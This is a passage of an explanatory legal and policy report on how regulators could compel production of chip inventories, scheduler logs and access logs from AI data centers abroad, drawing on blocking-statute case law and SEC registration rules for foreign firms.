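# Regulators' Access to Records Held at Overseas AI Data Centers

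## The records at issue and who can demand them

An AI data center houses thousands of specialized chips that train and run AI models. The company that runs one may have its headquarters in one country and its machines in another. Software on those machines records which jobs ran, on how many chips, and for which customer, as well as who logged in. These logs are usually stored at the same site. A government that wants to check on the company may therefore need records held in another country, where local law may forbid the company to hand them over.

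Courts and regulators have fought over bank records, trading ledgers and e-mail held abroad since the 1950s. Licensing would add an authority that lets a company operate only if it meets certain conditions. A licensed operator is a company that runs a large AI data center under such a license. Its home regulator is the authority that granted the license and wants the records, and the host country is where the data center and its records are located. Whether the home regulator gets the records depends first on which ones it asks for.

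### What a data center records

| Record | What it holds | What a regulator could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Model, serial number and location of each chip | Whether the declared chips are still there |
| Scheduler logs | User, start and end times, and chips assigned for each job | How much computing one customer used |
| Machine telemetry | Power draw, utilization, network traffic, faults | Whether the machines did the work in the scheduler logs |
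| Access logs | Staff entry to the site; staff and customer logins, with time and network address | Who reached the machines, and from where |
| Customer usage records | Name, billing address, payments, hardware rented, hours | Who the customer is and who pays |
| Customer content | Code, training data, models, prompts, outputs | What the customer built or asked |

Everything in the table except customer content is an operational record, which the operator makes for its own purposes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with large and small cloud companies and on their privacy policies. It found that the companies already collect customer details, billing data and cluster-wide measurements, and that some also collect measurements from individual machines. A license condition on operational records would therefore mostly require operators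 to keep and produce what they already log. By design, the companies generally cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data.

A customer can give a false name or disguise its network address, but Heim and colleagues judged it very hard or impossible for a customer to alter the record of which hardware it rented and for how many hours.

A regulator would want the chip inventory because outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but placed only 15% of them in identified facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have national authorities compare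 declared clusters with chip sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on how much computing each user consumes, and only two would make cloud companies verify their customers.

The scheduler is the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. From its log a regulator can estimate how much computation a customer performed:

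operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as its threshold for classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would reach this total in about 29 days. Ninety days of logs from one large cluster could show whether a customer had enough computing power to cross the threshold.

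Job records would not show which model the customer trained. *OmniPilot* (2026) tried to study AI services through the job history of an entire cluster, but could identify only 903 of 500,000 jobs as the kind of language-model serving it was studying. The scheduler's database recorded utilization and exit status, but nothing about the model or its speed. For privacy reasons, the study did not examine users' job scripts.

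Telemetry provides the utilization figure in the formula and a way to check the scheduler's logs. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) compared scheduler logs from an MIT cluster with power readings from each chip and found that their timestamps were five hours apart in the early part of the data. After correction, the median ratio of chips with power readings to chips assigned by the scheduler was 1.00. A regulator with only one of the two records could not have caught the error.

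The volume of records is a small obstacle to sending them abroad. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that compressed per-second telemetry takes up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day on an academic cluster. At that rate, 10,000 chips, with eight to a server, would produce between 2 and 11 terabytes in 90 days, which an operator with a fast connection can send within hours. Some operators log far more. The tracing system in *ARGUS* (2026), built for clusters of over 10,000 chips, times every small program that runs on a chip and samples the list of functions the training software is executing. Logs that detailed come close to customer content because function names can reveal how a customer builds its models.

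Access logs are relevant to rules on who may use chips remotely. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 US export controls did not stop a data center from renting computing power to users in countries where shipping the chips themselves would have required a license. The new rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. An investigator who doubts the name on an account would want to see when and from where its users logged in, and who paid.

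A licensing regulator has less need for customer content, because it can answer most questions about who used the chips and how heavily from operational records. Some proposals include customer content anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry with everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and saved copies of the model. Operational records are sensitive too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which is about a 504-chip cluster in a South Korean government program, withholds the cluster's metrics and utilization traces, citing contracts and confidentiality.

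### Territory, control and permission

A state can demand records because they are stored in its territory. International lawyers call this the territorial principle, and it gives the host country the most direct control over them, since its police can enter the building and take the disks.

A state can also demand records from a company under its jurisdiction, wherever the company keeps them. US courts ask whether the company has "possession, custody or control" of the records, essentially whether it can obtain them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the same idea to cloud and communications providers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. The paper uses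 investment as a proxy for computing capacity and takes an outside estimate that 54% of world capacity is in the United States. On that basis, it calculates that Washington could assert jurisdiction over about 76% of world capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the number is rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and 36% of the investment had no identifiable operator. More importantly here, the number overstates how many logs the United States could reach. The dataset counts a company as an operator if it runs the facility or provides the cloud service, but a company that only runs the facility may never hold its tenant's scheduler logs. A regulator has to find out which company runs the scheduler to know whom to ask for the logs.

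The remaining ground is permission. An authority that grants a license can require the company to produce records as a condition of holding it. If the company fails to produce them, the authority can suspend the license or refuse to renew it, without first persuading a court that it could have compelled production. This also works on foreign companies with no other tie to the home country, if they want something only that country can grant, such as access to advanced US chips. However, a license condition binds only the operator. The host country has not agreed to it, and host country law still applies to the data center and the people who work there.

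### Regulators and prosecutors

A prosecutor looks for evidence of a particular crime. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause before issuing a search warrant, and the warrant must describe what officers may take. A regulator checks whether a company follows the regulator's rules and generally needs no suspicion of a crime. It inspects the premises or sends a written demand under its statute or the company's license, and a court usually gets involved only if the company refuses.

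International law bars a state's officials from exercising their powers on another state's territory without that state's consent, so inspectors who can enter a site at home need the host government's agreement to enter one overseas. Without that agreement, the regulator has to order the company to send it the records.

Prosecutors can also use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. Most of these treaties are for criminal cases, so a licensing regulator that suspects only an inaccurate report may have no treaty to invoke.

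Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level usage data on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. An order for individual job and login entries would seek records that this proposal keeps confidential by default.

### Laws that hold records in place

A blocking statute prohibits people or companies from giving certain information to foreign authorities outside approved channels. Such a law may let an operator copy its logs to headquarters for ordinary business but still prohibit it from giving the same files to a foreign regulator.

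Data localization laws govern where data are stored, regardless of who requests them. Exclusive localization requires the operator to store the data only in the host country, so keeping a copy abroad is itself a breach. Copy-only localization requires one copy in the host country but allows others abroad. The difference matters a great deal to a home regulator, because an operator under a copy-only rule can comply with the host country's law and still send a copy home.

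A domestic mirror is a current copy of records created abroad, kept in the home regulator's country. It lets the regulator demand records held within its own borders. An exclusive localization law in the host country would make creating the mirror unlawful. A blocking statute might also prohibit it, since the host government could argue that sending a copy to the regulator's country only because the regulator requires it is already a disclosure to that regulator.

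### Whether any country licenses these facilities

As of December 2026, no country appears to license frontier computing facilities as such. This is hard to establish for the whole world but clear for the United States. Even two ambitious bills that Senator Mark Warner presented in July 2026, as described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), include no license to run the machines. One would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, but no power to approve or refuse them. The other would make data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more disclose their water and electricity use, their backup power and some facts about their land, but not their scheduler or access logs. The law firm thought the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

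State law has the same gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A California bill ties a reporting duty to a data center's business license, but the duty covers expected water use, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's computing threshold applies to models rather than to the data centers where companies train them.

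The closest existing models are export authorizations and financial registration. US export officials decide who may receive advanced chips and can attach conditions. When the government announced an authorization for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Financial regulators register some foreign firms on condition that the firms let them inspect their books. In both cases, the authority can ask for records because the company wants its approval.

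### One order, two sites

Suppose the United States did license such facilities, and an American company held a license covering one site in Abu Dhabi and another in France. Each site keeps its scheduler and access logs on its own servers, with no copy in the United States. The regulator hears that a customer has been renting chips on behalf of an undisclosed third party. It orders the company to produce 90 days of those logs from both sites within 14 days, but no customer content. At both sites the regulator can rely on control and permission, since the company is American and needs its license, but not on territory, since the logs are stored abroad.

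In Abu Dhabi, the operator must find out whose consent it needs before the logs leave the country. A local partner may share the site and may also run the scheduler. The chips may have arrived under a US export authorization with its own reporting terms, in which case the operator must also find out whether those terms entitle the regulator to the logs if the partner or the Emirati government objects.

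It is unclear whether the company may answer the regulator directly from France. France has a blocking statute, and the access logs identify employees and users, whose personal data can leave the EU only under certain conditions. If the request has to go through a French authority, the logs might not arrive within 14 days.

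## Court orders for foreign records and the first blocking statutes, 1958 to 1987

The site in France raises the question of whether a US judge can make a company produce records when producing them is a crime in the country where it keeps them. US courts have faced this question since the 1950s, and judges have mostly said yes. They have been more flexible about the penalty for not producing the records, especially when a company tried hard to comply.

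### A Swiss bank's files

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). During the Second World War, the U.S. government seized cash and shares worth more than $100 million, which it believed belonged to the German chemical company I. G. Farben. A Swiss holding company sued to get them back, claiming to own them. The government suspected that the holding company was a front for Farben and asked for the files of a Swiss bank, Sturzenegger & Cie., which the government said was practically the same business as the holding company.

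The trial court ordered the company to produce the files. Swiss officials forbade their release, citing laws on bank secrecy and economic espionage. The company then spent years collecting waivers from the bank's customers and permission from the Swiss government, and by July 1956 it had obtained more than 190,000 documents. These still fell short of what the order required, and the trial court dismissed the company's claim.

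The Supreme Court upheld the order but reversed the dismissal. It reasoned that the company had "control" over the files despite Swiss law, because otherwise people could hide the true owners of American assets behind any country that guaranteed secrecy. The company was also well placed to ask its own government for an exception. The Court reversed the dismissal because fear of prosecution was a weighty excuse and the company had made a real effort to comply. The company would still have to prove at trial, without the missing files, that it was not an enemy.

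An operator trying to keep its license would be in a similar position, since it too would have to show the government that it qualifies for what it wants. A regulator could accept that French law stopped the operator from sending its logs and still conclude that the operator had not shown it was following the rules. The operator would probably answer that *Rogers* protects companies that try in good faith to comply. But that protection came from a rule about lawsuits, which the Court read in light of the constitutional right to due process, so it is unclear how far the protection would limit a licensing authority.

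### Fines by the day

Later courts enforced their orders with daily fines that added up until the company complied. In *United States v. First National City Bank* (1968), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld a fine of $2,000 a day against a bank for not producing records held in Frankfurt, and a 60-day jail sentence for one of its officers.

The best-known cases involved the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. In September 1981 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates whether to bring criminal charges, demanded a customer's account records from the bank's branch in the Bahamas. The bank refused because Bahamian law punished such disclosures with up to two years in prison. The Eleventh Circuit rejected its appeal in *In re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982). The judges noted that Bahamian courts could order disclosure, so the secrecy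 was never absolute. Applying to a Bahamian court would have taken time and money, and that court could not help if the only crime was breaking US tax law. The judges also read *Rogers* narrowly, as a limit on dismissing a claim rather than a right to refuse a subpoena.

A second subpoena, issued in March 1983, covered records that the bank's branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands held on two people and three companies. This time the trial judge fined the bank $25,000 a day, and the total reached $1,825,000. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the fine in *In re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984). Only $100,000 of it covered days when Cayman law still blocked disclosure. The rest was for Bahamian records that the bank had failed to find, although the Bahamian attorney general had already allowed their release. An inspector from the bank eventually found most of them in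 an unlabeled box.

The Governor of the Cayman Islands authorized disclosure three days after the fine began to run, which suggests that the pressure helped. Even so, the bank did not deliver the last records until almost 11 months after it received the subpoena. The British and Cayman governments argued that US officials should have used a procedure the two sides had discussed in 1982, under which requests would go through the Cayman police and be answered in about a month. The court found that the United States had never agreed to be bound by that procedure.

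Both opinions relied heavily on the special role of grand juries, and the 1984 opinion also stressed the fight against drug trafficking. A regulator checking the accuracy of an operator's report could not claim either justification, so these cases are weaker support for its order than the large fines suggest.

The case of Marc Rich & Co. A.G., a Swiss commodity trader, showed the limits of a fine. A New York grand jury suspected that the company had moved at least $20 million of taxable income out of its American subsidiary. The Swiss parent had no US office, so prosecutors served the subsidiary with a subpoena addressed to the parent. The Second Circuit upheld a fine of $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, in *In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich* (1983). "The test for the production of documents is control, not location," the judges wrote. They found jurisdiction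 over the parent because the subsidiary did business in New York, both companies had the same five directors, two of whom lived in the United States, and the suspected tax fraud harmed the United States.

In August 1983 Marc Rich & Co. agreed to comply and promised never to use Swiss law as an excuse. Swiss officials then seized its documents three times over six months. The Second Circuit held the company to its promise in *In re Marc Rich & Co., A.G.* (1984). But it also said that a court cannot keep fining a company for failing to do something that has become impossible, and it sent the case back to find out whether the Swiss government now had all the missing documents. Meanwhile, Switzerland offered to supply documents if the United States applied under the Swiss law on mutual assistance.

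A licensed operator could give its regulator the same kind of promise. This would help if the operator were merely reluctant to comply, but it would help little once the host government had taken the disks.

### Joint ventures and other company groups

In all these cases the court had to decide whether the company in front of it controlled the records. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire distinguish two kinds of control in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*. A company has legal control if it has a right to obtain the records, and day-to-day control if it handles them in practice. On their reading of the cases, complete control of either kind is usually enough. Courts also demand more from a company that is a party to the case than from an outsider, because a party has a reason to hold back records that would hurt it. The CLOUD Act relies on this test without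 defining it.

A parent company usually controls the records of a subsidiary it wholly owns, since it can replace the directors if they refuse. A subsidiary cannot give orders to its parent, so courts deciding whether it controls the parent's records ask whether it gets them in the normal course of business, or whether it worked with the parent on the transaction in dispute.

Records held by affiliates, which share an owner or a brand but do not own each other, are harder to obtain. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to make an American accounting firm produce its Swiss affiliate's files because the American firm had no legal right to demand them. Courts in New York often ask whether a company has the practical ability to get the records, so they can reach a different result on the same facts.

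If the facts are unclear, a court can order the company to try to get the records, as happened at the start of the *Rogers* litigation. In a 1949 ruling, the trial judge told the Swiss company to make genuine efforts to get records from its subsidiaries and affiliates, and said the court would decide what to do if those efforts failed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted this ruling in *Societe Internationale, Etc. v. McGranery* (1953).

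If a local subsidiary wholly owned by the American company runs the Abu Dhabi site, a US court would very likely find control. If a joint venture runs it instead, and the American company owns 40% while the local partner's staff operate the scheduler, the American company might have neither kind of control, and a US order might get nothing from it. But if the American company's engineers in the United States administer the scheduler remotely, the company has day-to-day control of the logs even if the joint venture owns the disks.

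Before granting the license, a regulator can require the joint venture agreement to give the American company a right to the logs on demand. That would give the company the legal control that a 40% stake does not, although host country law could still prohibit the transfer.

### The French, British and Swiss laws

Foreign governments resented these orders, and they resented US antitrust investigations even more. France passed a blocking statute in 1968 to protect shipping records and broadened it in 1980. Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980. Switzerland already had Article 271 of its Criminal Code, which dates to a 1935 law passed after Nazi agents kidnapped an exiled journalist from Basel.

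| | France | Britain | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Requesting, seeking or disclosing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings | Complying with a foreign demand after a minister has prohibited compliance | Performing an official act, such as gathering evidence, on Swiss soil for a foreign state without permission |
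| Foreign administrative proceedings | Covered expressly | Covered; a minister can block demands made outside court proceedings | Covered |
| Permitted channel | A treaty or other international agreement | Direct compliance, unless a minister objects; otherwise a request to a British court | Mutual assistance or advance permission from the federal government |
| Maximum penalty | Six months in prison and €18,000; €90,000 for a company | Unlimited fine | Three years in prison or a monetary penalty |

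The French prohibition, Article 1 bis, applies automatically. It covers "any party" and both administrative and judicial proceedings. Read literally, it would apply to the regulator's staff who request the logs as well as to the operator that sends them. An operator might argue that a routine license check is not a "proceeding", but Article 1 applies whether or not there is one. It prohibits people and companies established in France from giving foreign authorities information that would harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests.

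The British law blocks nothing until a minister acts. In 1983 the government used it to stop British airlines from giving US investigators and courts documents about the collapse of Laker Airways, a low-cost carrier. The law would not normally require an American operator with a data center in England to get permission before sending its logs home. But a minister can block a licensing regulator's demand more easily than a demand in a lawsuit, because the Act lets the minister prohibit compliance with any demand made outside existing civil or criminal proceedings.

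Whether Switzerland's Article 271 applies depends on where someone gathers the evidence. An employee who collects logs in Zurich for a foreign regulator risks prosecution, but the law generally does not apply to copies that the company already keeps abroad. Swiss prosecutors do use the law, and in 2021 the country's highest court upheld the conviction of the head of an asset management firm for giving client files to the US Department of Justice.

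### *Aérospatiale*

The French law reached the US Supreme Court after a small French-built plane crashed in Iowa in August 1980. Three people sued the two French state-owned companies that made the plane and asked them for design documents and other evidence. The companies replied that French law made it a crime to answer except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty that lets a court in one country ask authorities in another to collect evidence for a civil or commercial case.

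In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Hague Evidence Convention was optional, but they split five to four over how much weight to give it. The majority refused to make litigants try the Convention first, because it would often be slow, expensive and less likely to produce the evidence. It told trial courts to weigh the facts and both countries' interests in each case, which lawyers call comity analysis. The four dissenters thought the majority gave the treaty too little respect.

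The majority gave the French blocking statute little weight. It said such a statute does not take away a US court's power to order production, even if obeying the order breaks the statute. In its view, a court should consider the statute only to the extent that its wording and enforcement show which kinds of information the foreign government cares about protecting. France could therefore give its law more weight in US courts by enforcing it.

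France did little to enforce its blocking statute for years. In the best-known case, the country's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine against a French lawyer who had sought information from a former director of a French insurer for use in US litigation. French prosecutors do not appear to have charged any company for obeying a US court order.

Companies still wanted more protection. Alerion's *French Blocking Statute, a revival* links their demands to US cases against Alstom, Société Générale and Airbus. In 2019 member of parliament Raphaël Gauvain called for better procedures and heavier sanctions, according to Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens* (2022), but the government reformed only the procedures.

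Since April 2022, a company that receives a foreign demand for information has had to report it without delay to SISSE, an economic security office in the French economy ministry. The law had required companies to notify a minister since 1980, but Debevoise's *French Blocking Statute* (2022) says the duty was rarely applied because there was no clear procedure. SISSE now gives an opinion within one month on whether the law covers the requested information, according to Jones Day's *France Adopts New Decree Reinforcing the Effectiveness of French Blocking Statute* (2022). SISSE's leaflet, *Comment réagir à une demande étrangère d'informations ?*, includes French subsidiaries of foreign companies among those that should report demands.

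The head of SISSE has reported that referrals rose fivefold after the reform, according to Skadden's *French Blocking Statute* (2024). Since companies had rarely reported anything before, a fivefold rise could still mean a modest number of cases. The company can show SISSE's opinion to the foreign authority, which gives an American judge evidence that the company told the French government about the request. In *Aérospatiale*, the appeals court could not tell from the record whether the companies had done so.

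### The French logs under the *Aérospatiale* factors

The Supreme Court listed five factors for judges to consider, which it took from a draft of an influential summary of US foreign relations law. Suppose the regulator asked a court to enforce its order for 90 days of scheduler and access logs from the French site.

| Factor | The French logs | Which side it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the records | Main evidence of who used the chips and how heavily | Regulator |
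| How specific the request is | Two kinds of log, one site, 90 days, no customer content | Regulator |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | The machines created the logs in France | Operator |
| Other ways to get the information | Billing records at headquarters; a request through French authorities | Unclear |
| US interests harmed by refusal, against French interests harmed by production | Enforcing a license, against protecting economic information and personal data | Probably the regulator |

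The parties would probably argue most about the fourth factor. Billing records might identify who paid, but they would not show who logged in or which jobs ran. The Hague Convention is for courts handling civil or commercial cases, so a regulator acting alone could not use it. If the United States and France had an agreement on exchanging licensing information, the operator could argue strongly that the regulator should use it first.

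The fifth factor depends partly on how the regulator writes its order. France has little reason to care how many chips a customer rented but more reason to protect the names in the access logs, so the regulator could first ask for the scheduler logs with account numbers in place of names, then request names only for the suspicious accounts. Lower courts often also consider the hardship of compliance and whether the company acted in good faith. An operator that went to SISSE on the first day would have a stronger claim to good faith than one that waited until the deadline.

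On balance, a US court would probably order production of the scheduler logs and at least some of the access logs. If the regulator suspended the license instead, the operator could challenge the suspension, and a judge might still have to weigh the same interests.

### Are blocking statutes paper shields?

Critics call blocking statutes paper shields, meaning that they look protective but do not stop an American order. Studies of the case law mostly support this. Geoffrey Sant's *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (2015) described a surge in US orders that require companies to violate foreign law. M. J. Hoda's *The Aérospatiale Dilemma* (2018) argued that US courts tend to disregard blocking statutes because foreign governments so rarely enforce them. Neither gives a success rate that an operator could rely on, and court opinions are a skewed sample because there is often no opinion when a foreign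 government consents or the two sides agree on a narrower request.

Some companies have won such cases. *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit* (Abbell, 1987) reports a decision that departed sharply from the Bank of Nova Scotia cases. The appeals court in Washington refused to punish a bank for declining to break a foreign country's law on that country's soil. The bank was not itself under suspicion and had acted in good faith. In *Cochran Consulting v. Uwatec USA* (1996), another appeals court threw out both the production orders and the penalties because Swiss law had prevented the defendants from complying.

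These wins have not ended the practice. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held three Chinese banks in contempt for defying what prosecutors still call "Bank of Nova Scotia" subpoenas. Its opinion, *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, concerned subpoenas that prosecutors had issued in December 2017. The same appeals court that had excused the bank in 1987 upheld the sanctions.

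Fines also give operators more reason to obey the American order than the French law. The maximum French fine for a company, €90,000, is about what Marc Rich had to pay every two days. If money were the only concern, an operator with valuable US business would normally break French law. However, its staff in France could go to prison, and they may refuse to copy the logs whatever headquarters tells them. A government can also seize the records, as Swiss officials did.

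The statutes are therefore a weak legal defense but still an effective way to delay disclosure. The Swiss company in *Rogers* was still collecting documents seven years after the first ruling against it, and the Bank of Nova Scotia took most of a year. A much shorter delay would matter at the French site, where an operator that asked SISSE for an opinion on the day it received the regulator's order could still be waiting when its 14 days ran out.

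## Access to records as a condition of financial registration

A regulator can avoid some of this delay by securing access to records before it lets a company into the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in stocks and bonds, does this with foreign brokers and swap dealers. The brokers have to keep copies of their records in the United States or promise to send them quickly. The swap dealers have to show that foreign law allows the SEC to see their records. The US audit regulator had a harder problem in China, where the government itself refused access until Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges.

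In all three cases the United States controls access to a market that foreign companies want to enter or stay in. That gives them a reason to resolve a conflict with foreign law instead of using it as a defense.

### Copies in the United States or a 14-day promise

Rule 17a-7 is the oldest of the three designs, and the form that brokers sign still cites it as "Rule X-17A-7", a numbering style the SEC used in the 1940s and 1950s. The rule covers any broker or dealer that registers with the SEC but has its legal seat or main place of business abroad. Under the text in LegalFix's *Records of non-resident brokers and dealers*, such a firm must keep "true, correct, complete and current copies" of its required records in the United States and tell the SEC the address.

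The required records include ledgers, order tickets, trade confirmations, customer accounts and employment documents, and the firm must keep many of them for at least six years. Some contain customers' names, addresses and tax numbers, so a privacy law in the firm's own country could easily apply to them.

A firm does not have to keep US copies if it signs an undertaking to send the SEC any of these records on demand, at its own expense. The SEC sends its demand by registered mail, and the firm then has 14 days to deliver the copies to Washington or a regional office. The undertaking also binds whoever takes over the firm.

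A firm is exempt from keeping copies of its records in the United States only if it delivers them within 14 days. A firm that misses the deadline therefore breaks its promise and loses the exemption. The only firms outside the rule are a small group that register solely to deal in futures on securities and do not belong to a national exchange or securities association. The rule makes no exception for a firm whose home country forbids disclosure.

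The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) estimates that the rule covers about 53 firms, and that each spends about an hour a year on the paperwork, at a combined cost of $18,232. The estimate rose from 30 firms because the SEC changed how it counts them, and now uses the main place of business that firms give in their financial reports.

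These figures make the rule look almost free, which is misleading for anyone thinking of copying it. The hour covers preparing and submitting documents, and probably excludes most of the cost of maintaining a second full set of records. The estimate also does not separate firms that keep US copies from firms that signed the undertaking. The SEC reviews the records only in an examination or investigation. Firms spend little on honoring the undertaking if the SEC seldom requests records, and the estimate does not show how often firms have met the 14-day deadline.

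Another weakness of the undertaking is that nobody has to check beforehand whether the firm can lawfully keep it. A French broker could sign in good faith and not discover that it could not lawfully comply until the SEC's letter arrived.

### A lawyer's opinion before entry

The SEC tried to close this gap in its rules for dealers in security-based swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on the shares or debt of one company or a small group of companies. One common type pays out if a company defaults on its bonds. Congress required the dealers to register after the 2008 financial crisis.

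The SEC (2015) adopted Rule 15Fb2-4, which requires dealers based abroad to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. Each dealer must also certify that it can lawfully give the SEC access to its books and submit to inspections at its offices, and that it will do so. A lawyer must give a formal opinion that the dealer can lawfully do both, but the opinion need not address whether it will.

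Foreign privacy, secrecy and blocking laws complicated the rule before any dealer had registered. Credit Suisse and UBS told the SEC that Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code could stop them from sending it data without Swiss approval. Swiss law also protected bank customers' information unless the customers waived that protection, and the Swiss financial regulator had to be involved in some way in any inspection at a Swiss bank. Other commenters complained that American dealers with offices abroad faced the same foreign laws but did not need a lawyer's opinion.

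Several commenters asked the SEC to follow the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most other kinds of swaps. The Commission requires dealers to produce their records promptly but makes an exception for blocking, privacy and secrecy laws. The SEC declined in a release adopted in December 2019 (SEC 2020) because it considered access to records and the ability to inspect dealers essential to regulating them. Such an exception also lets a foreign government decide what the US regulator sees by passing a law that triggers it.

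The SEC made the opinion easier to write by limiting its scope. The opinion has to cover only records about the dealer's US business and the financial records needed to check its capital and margin (the money it holds against losses). It can leave out trades made before the dealer applied. It has to address only the law of the country where the dealer keeps the records, and a dealer with copies in several countries can choose one whose law allows access.

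If the records are in the United States, the opinion only has to state that they are there, though it must still address inspections. A dealer whose home law forbids it to answer the SEC directly might therefore solve most of its problem by keeping a US copy, provided its home law allows it to make one.

A dealer can also rely on the consent of the people named in its records. European banks warned that consent was an unreliable basis, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given and lets people withdraw it at any time. One trade association doubted that dealers could get valid consent from their own employees. The SEC replied that it did not require anyone to use consents, and that withdrawing one would not undo earlier trades. But the dealer would still have to give the SEC the records. The SEC had earlier suggested that a dealer might have to stop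 trading swaps with a customer who refused consent.

The other way to overcome a secrecy law is through an agreement between regulators. In its proposal, the SEC said it could accept an agreement that required it to notify the foreign regulator of an inspection and let that regulator's staff come along, but not one that prevented timely inspections, either by its terms or in practice.

### Conditional registration

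Some dealers could not get a clean opinion before they had to register, because their governments were still negotiating with the SEC. The SEC feared that if it turned these dealers away, they would cut their US business to stay below the size at which they had to register, and that this would disrupt trading in the US market.

The SEC decided to let dealers register conditionally if they cannot yet give it access to their records. The dealer files an opinion naming a future event that would give the SEC access, such as an agreement with the foreign regulator or customers giving their consent. Meanwhile, the dealer must follow the same rules as other registered dealers, including a separate duty to provide records promptly.

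The compliance date was October 6, 2021. If none of the named events happened within 24 months, the SEC could start proceedings to deny registration, but it did not have to. It said it would consider whether a foreign regulator was still working on an approval. The deadline therefore put some pressure on dealers and their governments.

SEC staff (2024) set out, in answers to dealers' questions, which qualifications they would accept in an opinion or certification. The answers have no legal force, but they show how a regulator can keep qualifications from making a lawyer's opinion meaningless.

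| Staff accept an opinion that | Staff refuse an opinion that |
|---|---|
| Depends on getting the consents described in the 2019 release | Adds other assumptions or reservations to satisfy foreign law |
| Takes account of an agreement between regulators | Relies on that agreement in place of the lawyer's own conclusion |
| Covers only the relevant records, in the countries where the dealer keeps them | Leaves out another business line whose records relate to the US business |
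| Leaves out trades made before the dealer applied | Covers only one branch or subsidiary of the dealer |
| Depends on a named future event that would secure access | Tells the SEC not to rely on it, or disclaims the lawyer's liability |

The last refusal matters because a lawyer who may have to answer for an opinion has more reason to get it right. The dealer must also recertify, with a revised opinion, within 90 days of any legal change that affects the SEC's access.

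### What happened when the dealers registered

The registration figures show no sign of the feared withdrawal. The SEC had expected about 22 foreign dealers to register, and 27 had done so by 2024, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* for the registration rules. The SEC estimates that a lawyer's opinion costs about $25,000, which is small for an international bank. However, the figures would not include a dealer that shrank its US business to avoid registering, and the SEC's concessions may have kept others from withdrawing.

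*Security-Based Swap Dealer Statistics* (Loon, 2025) counted 53 registered dealers at the end of 2024, 30 of them with their main address outside the United States. (The SEC's lower figure of 27 appears to use a different definition of a foreign dealer.) All 53, including the 23 based in the United States, were still only conditionally registered more than a year after the 24-month point. A dealer keeps that status until the SEC grants or denies ongoing registration, and the SEC had not yet granted it to anyone. The foreign dealers' conditional status is therefore not evidence that the SEC failed to secure access to their records. Loon's figures do not show how many foreign dealers had filed conditional opinions.

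Most of the foreign dealers were in countries where the SEC already had a cooperation agreement with the local regulator. Twenty-one were in Britain, France, Germany, Spain or Switzerland, where the SEC lets dealers meet some US requirements by following local rules. It can do this only after reaching such an agreement. Canada had six more dealers, Australia, Ireland and Sweden had one each, and the Gulf had none.

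France's blocking statute did not keep the four dealers in France out of the US market, which is encouraging for a regulator that wants logs from a French data center. But the SEC made its agreement with French regulators that already supervised the same firms and had their own reasons to cooperate. A computing regulator would have no obvious French counterpart to make such an agreement with.

### Chinese audit papers

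A lawyer's opinion is of little use if the foreign government has already refused access. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) faced such a refusal in China for more than 15 years. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges. Its inspectors read the audit papers, which record what the auditors checked, what they found and why they approved the company's accounts. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and gave it authority over all auditors of US-listed companies, including foreign ones.

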